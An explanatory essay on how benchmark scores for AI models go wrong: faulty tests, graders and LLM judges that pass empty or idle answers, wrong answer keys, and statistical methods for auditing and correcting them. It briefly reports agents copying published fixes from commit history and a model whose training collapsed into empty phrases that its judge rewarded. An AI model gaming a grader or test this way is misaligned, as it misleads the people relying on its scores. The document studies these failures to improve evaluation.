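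Low-coverage tests account for some of these passes because they make a task easier. The agents judged them to be the main fault in about 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in about 69 (9.4%). Even if the model passed all of these tasks, it also passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers' count.

This is possible because models can still pass some broken tasks. When a strict test accepts only one implementation, a model may produce it by following the style of the surrounding code. When a task leaves out a requirement, the model may guess it correctly or remember it from training. Some agents also copied the published fix from the project's commit history. The Decoder reports that this led the analytics firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark from its coding index.

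So the 80.3% score includes credit for incomplete solutions and omits credit for some correct ones. An evaluator can't correct it by subtracting 30 points or dividing by the share of sound tasks. Removing the broken tasks and recalculating would help, but the reviewers disagreed about which tasks were broken, most of all over low-coverage tests. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and this time didn't name a replacement.

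### Checks that pass unfinished work

Benchmarks for agents that book flights or edit documents often grade the end result, such as the final state of a database or the contents of a file. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Sometimes the correct response is to refuse a refund, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing can also pass. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found 5 such tasks among the 115 retail tasks, or about 4%.

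The idle agent behaves the same way every time, so its single-sample accuracy, coverage and all-correct rate on the airline tasks are all 38%. A real agent with an all-correct rate of 40% would look barely more reliable than one that never does anything. Some other τ-bench tasks require only that the reply contain a short string such as "4", and an agent can pass them by sending the customer everything in the database.

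In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic checks would detect a serious error in office documents. Coding models had written 603 sets of checks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each reference document. None of the 38 sets of checks failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 lowered the score by at most 10.7%, because the number was only one of many items in a weighted average. Testing a grader on correct answers can reveal only false negatives, so checking for false positives requires deliberately wrong answers.

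Checks on end results also reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) documents eight valid solutions that were rejected by the checks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, because the agents had taken an unexpected route. It proposes that a valid checker should test exactly what the task states. The Pylint and SymPy tests check for more than their tasks state, while the office checks tested for less.

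### Language models as judges

A language model can treat "$5" and "5 dollars" as the same answer, and it can grade an essay or a financial report for which no exact match exists. The model acting as judge typically receives the question, the reference answer, the response and instructions, and it returns a verdict and a reason. But when Shi and colleagues gave a judge three identical copies of a piece of work, it scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175 out of 1.

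A judge's competence matters most on hard questions. Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and its creators trained a small model called Omni-Judge to grade the answers. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, checked every problem by hand. They repaired what they could and set aside 247 problems that a judge can't grade against a short reference answer, such as those asking for a proof. They then had five models answer the other 4,181 and graded every answer with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini.

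| Model | Accuracy according to Omni-Judge | Accuracy according to GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked third when Omni-Judge graded the answers and first when GPT-5 mini graded the same answers. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi about 4 points higher.

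To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Some of these cases had a faulty question or reference answer. Of the 84 remaining cases where it was clear which judge was wrong, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 (96.4%), usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and GPT-5 had written (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

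Other cases were harder to judge. One reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. For n = 3, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the formula also gives 4. But showing that the two agree for every n takes a proof, and a judge that can't do this kind of mathematics has to guess.

The 96.4% applies only to answers on which the two judges disagreed, about 8% of GPT-5's answers. It isn't Omni-Judge's overall error rate, and it leaves out any answers that both judges got wrong. GPT-5's two scores differ by only about one point, despite 338 disagreements, because the disagreements went in both directions. Omni-Judge must have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Most of its errors on GPT-5's answers therefore cancelled out in the score, but its errors on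 Gemini's answers clearly did not.

A judge is also likely to overlook mistakes that it would make itself. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a cheap check for this, in which the judge attempts the tasks it will grade. On a programming task about time intervals, the more expensive of two judges succeeded once in three tries, and it praised submissions containing a bug that also appeared in its own solutions. The cheaper judge solved the task all three times and didn't make this grading error. Three tries are very few, but the test cost pennies, and it is a better guide to a judge's reliability on a task than the judge's price.

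Sometimes the judge never receives the material it needs. Shi and colleagues had a judge grade a financial memo that was known to be perfect, and the memo got only half marks. The software that prepared the memo for grading had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge still gave credit for the charts, though it couldn't see them. When a vision model described the charts for the judge, the memo's score rose to 0.98. The judge could also catch a real error in another submission, where a chart showed a loss as a gain.

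### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao and colleagues discovered a stranger weakness while training a model with rewards from a judge that compared its answers with reference answers. The training run went wrong when the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking correct.

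The researchers then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges, along with the question and the reference answer. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, Claude 4 Sonnet marked a blank space correct in 57.7% of cases, Omni-Judge in 49.4%, GPT-4o in 29.0% and OpenAI's o1 in 8.5%. The rates varied a lot between subjects. On a set of general questions from many fields, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted no blanks.

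Larger judges didn't always accept fewer empty answers. Averaged over all ten responses and five sets of questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6%. Judges that graded ordinary answers well could also accept empty ones. Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B were both right at least 94% of the time on VerifyBench, but that benchmark contains real attempts at an answer, so it doesn't test whether a judge rejects empty answers.

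Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, worked much better on mathematics. On grade-school problems, it cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 87.6% to zero. A plausible explanation is that a judge that sees the question solves the problem itself, finds that its result matches the reference, and credits the response. On general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

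Zhao and colleagues also trained judges on 20,000 additional examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution, with the verdict "no". These judges accepted almost none of the empty responses and judged real ones about as accurately as before.

The judges in these experiments are now old, but graders can still give full marks to empty work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in WildClawBench, a benchmark for agents, in which the agent had to summarise a chapter. The agent read the chapter but stopped without writing a summary. The grading software gave the empty file a perfect score, even though its own validity check had marked the file invalid.

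It is easy to test a grader before using it by submitting work that should clearly fail or pass. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, graded an empty folder and a report that described a complete analysis but had no output files. Both got an outcome score of zero on every task, and the judge found no evidence for anything in the report. The correct answers scored about 1.0, so the graders weren't just rejecting everything.

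### Correcting a score for known errors

If people mark some of the answers that a judge has graded, the evaluator can estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct the score. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which the formulas in the previous section call t. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or 1 − f. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the earlier formula for the chance that a sample passes becomes

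observed accuracy = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

true accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

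Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 accepts 30% of a model's answers. The formula gives a true accuracy of (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235. At that accuracy, 235 of 1,000 answers are correct. The judge accepts about 223 of those and about 77 of the 765 wrong ones, for a total of 300, or 30%.

The same judge underrates strong models. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy will be 86.5%, because the judge has many correct answers to wrongly reject and few wrong ones to accept. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true accuracy of 67%, so the judge overrates models below that level and underrates models above it. This shrinks every measured gap between models to 85% of its true size.

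The correction depends on good estimates of the error rates. If the judge had accepted only 5% of the answers, the formula would give −6%, which is impossible, and the likeliest reason would be a wrong estimate of the specificity. For a judge that has graded a very large number of answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula reduces to

standard error ≈ √[(1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

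where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that people have marked. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

With 20 wrong and 20 correct answers marked, the 23.5% in the example could be from about 11% to 36%. With 100 of each, the range narrows to about 18% to 29%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because most of the model's answers are wrong. If 160 of the 200 marked answers are wrong, the range is slightly narrower, about 19% to 28%. Lee and colleagues propose marking a small pilot set first and using it to decide how to divide the rest.

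More labels don't help if the judge's error rates were measured on a different model's answers. Suppose two models are both right half the time, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for one and 0.80 for the other. The raw scores are 52.5% and 57.5%. Correcting both with a specificity of 0.90 gives 50% and 55.9%, which widens a false gap from 5 points to 5.9.

Such differences are common. A judge with the same sensitivity and specificity for every model would rank the models correctly, apart from chance, because a higher true accuracy would always produce a higher score. Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini ranked Kimi and Gemini in opposite orders, each by at least three points, so at least one judge must have had different error rates for different models.

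*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where correcting for a judge's errors made a comparison much less accurate. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma was 33 points behind, and the 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind wrongly ruled out Gemma being the better model.

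The reason is the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Fiedler also estimated the rates separately for each model, which removed the confident mistake but gave an interval more than 100 points wide.

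Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the accuracy that people measured on a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it based on how the judge's scores on the full test differ from its scores on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so a bad judge does little harm. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

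Even a decent judge can rank two models in the wrong order when they are close. On mathematics, Gemma was truly ahead by 0.3 points, but correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models put it 8.9 points behind, and the interval again excluded zero. The judge's error rates for the two models had not differed clearly enough for anyone to expect this mistake. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim if they are low or differ between models.

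## Errors in answer keys and questions

Even a grader that compares every answer to the key perfectly will mark a correct answer wrong if the key is wrong. MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. One question asks what to call a virus such as influenza that emerges suddenly and spreads globally. "Pandemic" is one of the options, but the key gives a different answer, so a model that correctly chooses "pandemic" loses credit.

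*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2025) reports many such faults. The pandemic question has a *wrong key*, because it has one correct answer and the key names another. Other questions are *ambiguous*, such as a law question that doesn't say which country's law applies. Others have *no valid answer*. In some chemistry questions, a copying error turned part of the question into option A and pushed out option D. If D was the correct answer, no correct option remains.

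An evaluator who finds a wrong answer key can correct it and regrade the answers already collected. If the question itself is faulty, someone has to rewrite or delete it, and the models have to answer any rewritten version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 two problems in a hard mathematics benchmark were found to have faults that had affected earlier scores. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the old answers, and GPT-5.2 Pro was among the models found to have solved the problem.

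### How wrong keys change a score

Let a be a model's true accuracy, e the share of items with a wrong key, and m the chance that the model's answer to such an item matches the wrong key. The sound items contribute a(1 − e) to the score and the others contribute e·m, so

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + e·m

Suppose 6.5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and no model matches a wrong key. A model with a true accuracy of 99% scores 0.99 × 0.935, or 92.6%, and one with a true accuracy of 97% scores 90.7%. The gap in accuracy barely shrinks, but the relative gap in error rates shrinks a lot. The second model makes three times as many real mistakes as the first, while its measured error rate is only about a quarter higher (9.3% against 7.4%).

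On multiple-choice questions, models sometimes match a wrong key by making a mistake. If a model that misses the correct option is equally likely to pick each of the other three, m is (1 − a)/3. The wrong keys then lower the 99% model's score by 6.4 points, but lower the score of a model with a true accuracy of 40% by only 1.3 points. Every gap between models shrinks by about 9%, and their order stays the same.

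Memorising the key can change the order. Suppose the 97% model saw the benchmark during training and remembers half of the wrong keys.

| True accuracy | Chance of matching a wrong key | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 92.6% |
| 97% | 0% | 90.7% |
| 97% | 50% | 93.9% |

The weaker model now ranks first, and its score is above 93.5%, the highest possible without matching some wrong answers in the key. A score above that limit is a warning sign.

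More generally, if model A's true accuracy is higher than model B's by g, model B still gets the higher score when

e × (m for B − m for A) > (1 − e) × g

If 6.5% of the answer keys are wrong and model A has a true lead of two points over model B, B has to match the wrong keys 29 percentage points more often than A to overtake it. If the lead is 0.2 points, three percentage points are enough. Wrong keys are therefore most likely to reorder models with similar scores, as the best models on an old benchmark usually have.

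### MMLU and GSM8K

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. For each one, they judged whether the wording and options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key matched it. They also looked up the original source when they could find it. More than 9% of the 5,700 questions had a fault. Sampling 100 questions from every subject gives small subjects too much weight, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%. That figure includes unclear questions as well as wrong keys, so a model can still get credit on some of the faulty questions.

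The faults were unevenly spread across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions had one, and about a third had a wrong key, probably because of errors in copying questions from a textbook. In formal logic, the key for one question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although the two formulas are equivalent. The experts agreed perfectly on what counted as a fault in formal logic but less so in virology, where their agreement was 0.67 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect).

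When the researchers scored only the sound virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to first. Only 43 questions were left, so each was worth more than two percentage points, and part of the jump may be luck. They also report that GPT-4's accuracy on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% when only sound questions were counted, which can't be right. GPT-4 missed only 9 of the 100 questions, so it could score that low only if 15 or fewer were sound, and even virology, the subject with the fewest sound questions, had 43.

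In professional law and formal logic, models did about as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the incorrect answer keys. This is plausible for formal logic, but many law questions count as faulty only because they don't specify American law. A model can guess the jurisdiction and give the expected answer without having seen the question.

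*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems, after the questions were revised. The paper estimates that about 5% of the questions were invalid. Good models solve nearly all of the valid questions, so a is close to 1 for all of them and the formula becomes 1 − e + e·m. Their scores then differ mainly in how often their answers match the wrong keys, and a model can rank near the bottom because it answers those questions correctly.

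### Harder questions, more errors

Experts write the questions for the hardest benchmarks, and few other people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam is one of these benchmarks and covers many academic fields. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The benchmark's makers responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index of model capabilities with HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version.

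FrontierMath had an even larger problem with errors. It consists of unpublished mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and other mathematicians reviewed each one before its release. At the launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities as well as faults in the answer key or the checking script.

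In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. A month later it released a corrected version. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. That is six to eight times the early estimates. Human reviewers may have missed so many errors because checking a problem that takes days to solve can also take days. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems, so a reviewer could start from a complete solution that disagreed with the key.

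In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right, so m should be close to zero. If no model could get credit for any of these 19 problems, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was 62%. The real limit was probably somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes reach the expected answer to a badly stated problem.

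### Questions that every model misses

Many errors in a benchmark can lower every model's score without changing the ranking. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same answer. One question asks whether a certain index, used alone, is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. All twelve models answered no, but the answer in the key is yes. Another question refers to a figure that isn't in the dataset.

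The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 questions: the 107 that every model had missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model had solved. They mixed the groups together and withheld from the auditor each question's group and the models' answers. The auditor answered each question before judging its key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined every flag, and a flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

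| Group of questions | Audited | Flags that stood |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all twelve models | 107 | 65 |
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 60 |
| Solved by all twelve models (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

Only 22 of the 125 flags were for plainly wrong keys. Most were for questions that were ambiguous or had a second, equally defensible answer.

Discarding all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except that it separated DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had tied at 86.83%. Afterwards, Flash had 89.87% and Pro had 89.56%. These percentages imply that Pro had received credit for 28 of the discarded questions and Flash for 19. Most of the other models were too far apart for a difference of nine questions to change their order. More than half of the discarded questions could not have affected the order, because every model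 had missed them.

### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Experts can't check every question in every benchmark, so researchers look for ways to choose which ones to check. One way is to compare models' results. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so if the weak models get a question right and the strong models get it wrong, the answer key may contain an error.

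Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on a benchmark. The correlation between getting a particular item right and the overall score, which statisticians call the *item-total correlation*, is 0.87 if only the two best models get the item right and −0.87 if only the two worst do. Truong and colleagues combine it with two measures of how well the results on an item agree with the results on every other item.

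They justify these measures by starting from the usual practice of summing up a model's performance in a single average score. If that average contains everything the results reveal about the model's ability, the results must follow the *Rasch model*,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

where θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. The chance rises with ability on every item, so success on one item can't be negatively correlated with success on another. An item with clearly negative correlations breaks the assumption and deserves a closer look.

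Truong and colleagues tested the measures on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which an earlier manual revision had marked as invalid. Their measures found the invalid questions faster than simpler measures did, such as how much the models disagreed, but none found every invalid question. On nine benchmarks, experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions as flawed. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions if enough models have already been run on it.

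A good question can also have a negative correlation if it tests a skill that the strongest models happen to lack, such as knowledge of a particular language. The method also can't detect a fault in a question that every model gets wrong, because a result that never varies can't correlate with anything.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more flexible version of the same idea. *Item response theory* is a family of models, originally for human exams, that estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the items together. The Rasch model is its simplest member. Land and Bikel's version has four numbers for each item:

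chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − z)))

Here s is how steeply the chance of matching the key changes with ability, c is that chance for a very weak model, and d is that chance for a very strong one. On a sound item, d should be close to 1, however hard the item is. If the key is wrong, the strongest models hardly ever match it, so d is close to 0 and the curve falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel fit each item once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, then rank the items by how much better the second curve fits the results.

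They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. It based this on the combined assessments of several strong models, not on human expert review, so the 95% mostly shows that the statistics agree with strong models' direct assessments of the items. A much simpler rule, ranking items by how many of the ten best models answered differently from the key, did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

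Many of the errors came from older benchmarks. Mistakes in GSM8K, for example, reappear in later datasets that reuse its questions, sometimes in many variants, and correcting GSM8K doesn't remove them from those datasets.

The same analysis can identify models that agree with wrong labels suspiciously often. Four of the seven benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better of several responses, which is what reward models learn to do. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its m in the formula for observed accuracy is unusually high. Its developers trained it on 40 million public comparisons, which may have included items from the benchmarks or data tuned to them. Land and Bikel note that it is impossible to tell which happened from the models' answers alone.

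### Agents that read the benchmark

A language model can also look for faults directly. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto Benchmark Audit, in which a coding agent reads a task's instructions, reference answer, tests and software environment. The agent reports each fault it finds with evidence, a severity rating and a suggested repair. Unlike the statistical methods, the audit needs no earlier results, so it can check a benchmark before anyone uses it.

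The researchers ran the agent on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major fault, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The share was 13.2% in mathematics, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. These figures include missing software and badly written tests as well as wrong answer keys, so they aren't comparable with the 6.49% for MMLU.

Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and partly confirmed another 18%. If the 73% rate held across all the benchmarks, about a fifth of the tasks would have a major fault instead of a quarter. It may not, because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks and the highest fault rates were in medicine and safety, where reasonable people might dispute more of the findings. The agent also misses some faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently proposed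 repairs for 21 faults. The agent found 14 of them in an audit where it also had records of earlier attempts at the tasks.

### When all the models reject the key

The simplest sign of a faulty answer key is that every model gives the same answer and the key lists a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a test of this by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it was different from the key's.

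The experts who worked with Gema had already found errors in 34 of these keys. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the others and couldn't settle the remaining six. So the key was wrong in all 63 settled cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP if somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

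But the signal found only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that the earlier experts had corrected. Requiring all twelve models to agree makes false alarms rare, but it missed the other 51 errors because at least one model matched the wrong key or gave some other answer.

The signal also becomes much less reliable on harder questions. Let r be the chance that all the models agree on the same answer against a wrong key, and s the chance that they do so against a correct key. With a share e of wrong keys,

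share of unanimous disputes that are key errors = e·r / (e·r + (1 − e)·s)

For MMLU, r was 34/85, or 40%. At that rate, if 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the models share the same mistake on one sound question in a thousand, 95% of the unanimous disputes are key errors. The share falls to 17% if they make the same mistake on one in ten.

Shared mistakes are common on difficult material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports that a medical system's eight candidate answers all agreed on 29% of the questions in MedXpertQA, an expert-level set. According to the key, 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong, so the system unanimously gave an answer that differed from the key on 23% of all the questions. Some of those keys may be faulty, but the system was probably wrong on most of these questions. Eight answers from one system are also weaker evidence of a faulty key than answers from twelve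 models by three companies, because a single gap in the system's knowledge can affect all eight.

Other researchers treat unanimous disagreement with the key only as a reason to check a question. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) used three models on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. All three disagreed with the key on 134 questions (8.9%), which the researchers published as candidates for human review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious GPQA-Diamond questions by hand. One had a key that was probably wrong, one was ambiguous, and on the third the key was right and the models had chosen a wrong option. The paper compares two ways of getting an answer from reasoning that was cut short. Discarding all 140 suspicious questions changed the average gap between the two methods only from 4.1 to 4.4 points.

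### Auditing only the failures

Many audits focus on items that models get wrong, and some also use models to check the answer key. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, covered only tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently. One objection is that this kind of audit will raise scores even if the benchmark has no errors.

Checking only the answer keys for items a model failed can inflate its score. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right and every key is correct. An auditor reviews the 200 failures and wrongly discards 20. The score rises from 80% to 800/980, or 81.6%. If the auditor instead replaces those 20 keys with the model's answers, the score rises to 82%.

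Such an audit can also favour one model over another, because the auditor looks only at the first model's failures. Suppose a second model also gets 800 items right, including half of the 20 discarded ones. Its score is now 790 out of 980, or 80.6%, so it appears to be a point worse than the first model even though the two were equally good.

A selective audit also leaves in faulty items that the models pass, but each of these usually inflates a high score much less than wrongly discarding a sound item that the models fail. For a model that gets 87% of N items right, discarding a failed item raises the score by about 0.87/N, whereas discarding a passed one lowers it by about 0.13/N. Wrongly discarding a failed item therefore inflates the score nearly seven times as much as keeping a faulty item that the model passed.

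The medical audit gives a rough idea of the size of both effects. Every model had solved 1,448 of the questions, and the auditor checked 60 of these and flagged none. With a sample that small, up to about 5% of the 1,448, or 70 questions, could still be faulty. Discarding 70 would lower DeepSeek V4 Flash's corrected score only from 89.9% to 89.6%. False alarms could matter more. If a quarter of the 125 flags were wrong, which is close to the share of Auto Benchmark Audit's findings that reviewers didn't fully confirm, restoring those questions would lower the score to about 89.1%. This is still more than two points above the original 86.8%, so the bias could explain part of the rise but probably not most of it.

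The auditor may share the models' mistakes. On 59 of the flagged questions, at least eight models agreed on an answer that differed from the key, and the second reviewer gave the same answer as the models on 45 of these. This would happen if the keys were wrong, but also if all the models had learned the same error. Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the models' answers from the auditor, but the auditor can still make the same mistake independently. They have released the flagged questions so that clinicians can check them.

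The audit also skipped 1,076 questions on which the four leading models agreed with each other but the twelve models' results were mixed. Any question that all four missed and a weaker model solved would fit the pattern Land and Bikel look for, so the skipped questions may include some of the faults most likely to affect the ranking.

One version of Auto Benchmark Audit reads records of models' attempts, which could make it more likely to blame a task that the models failed. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test to support their view that failures don't drive the additional findings. Reviewers also fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings from this version on SWE-bench Verified, so most of those findings are probably sound. But the reviewers saw only tasks that the auditor had flagged, so their check can't show how many faults remain among the tasks that models pass.

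A random sample avoids this bias. Gema's experts checked their 100 questions per subject regardless of how any model had answered, so they could find errors that raised scores as well as errors that lowered them. Yue and Vance could also use these results to count the errors that unanimous disagreement had missed. Checking random questions takes a lot of work for each error found if only a few percent are faulty, so evaluators can use the quicker signals to find errors to repair and a random sample to estimate how many are left.

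## How benchmark design shapes the score

A benchmark can give a misleading score even if its answer key and grader are perfect. A model can get some answers right by guessing or by having memorized them in training. The questions may be too easy to distinguish between good models, and the scoring rule may make steady progress look sudden. Most of these problems have remedies, but the remedies have drawbacks.

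### The guessing floor

A model that knows nothing will get about 25% on questions with four options. If a model knows the answer to a share κ of the questions and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, then

observed accuracy = κ + (1 − κ) / m

Solving for κ gives the usual correction for guessing:

κ = (observed accuracy − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

With four options, a score of 70% becomes 60%, and 25% becomes zero.

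The correction for guessing doesn't change the order of models on a benchmark where every question has the same number of options, but it matters more for comparing benchmarks. MMLU has four options per question, and a revised version, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten. In *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), ten models averaged 79% accuracy on a sample of MMLU and 63% on a sample of MMLU-Pro. If every MMLU-Pro question had ten options, the corrected averages would be 72% and 59%, so easier guessing on MMLU would explain about three points of the 16-point gap.

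The formula assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options but no more will be right half the time, and its corrected score will be one third, as if it could identify the answer to a third of the questions. The correction also makes random error in the score a third larger on four-option questions, because it divides by 0.75.

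### Answering from the options alone

A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the question asks which item belongs in a recycling bin: used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates or leftover medicine. A model that sees only the options might pick the can because it is the only drink, a shortcut that has nothing to do with recycling. But it might also notice that the can is the only item that is easy to recycle and infer the question from that, which takes the same knowledge as answering the question normally.

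To distinguish shortcuts from inferring the missing question, the researchers had three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the question. They counted a shortcut only if the majority answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the models got 83% of the answers right without seeing the questions, but only 6% of the questions counted as having shortcuts. The true figure may be higher because a model could have memorized a question instead of inferring it, and the researchers found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online.

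### The BenchMarker audit

BenchMarker is a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions for shortcuts, copies online, and violations of 19 rules educators use to write exams. For example, every wrong option should be plausible, and the grammar shouldn't hint at the answer. The best models agreed with human labels about 82% of the time on shortcuts and writing errors, and 71% of the time on copies. When they were wrong about copies, they had usually missed one, so BenchMarker probably underestimates the share of questions that are online.

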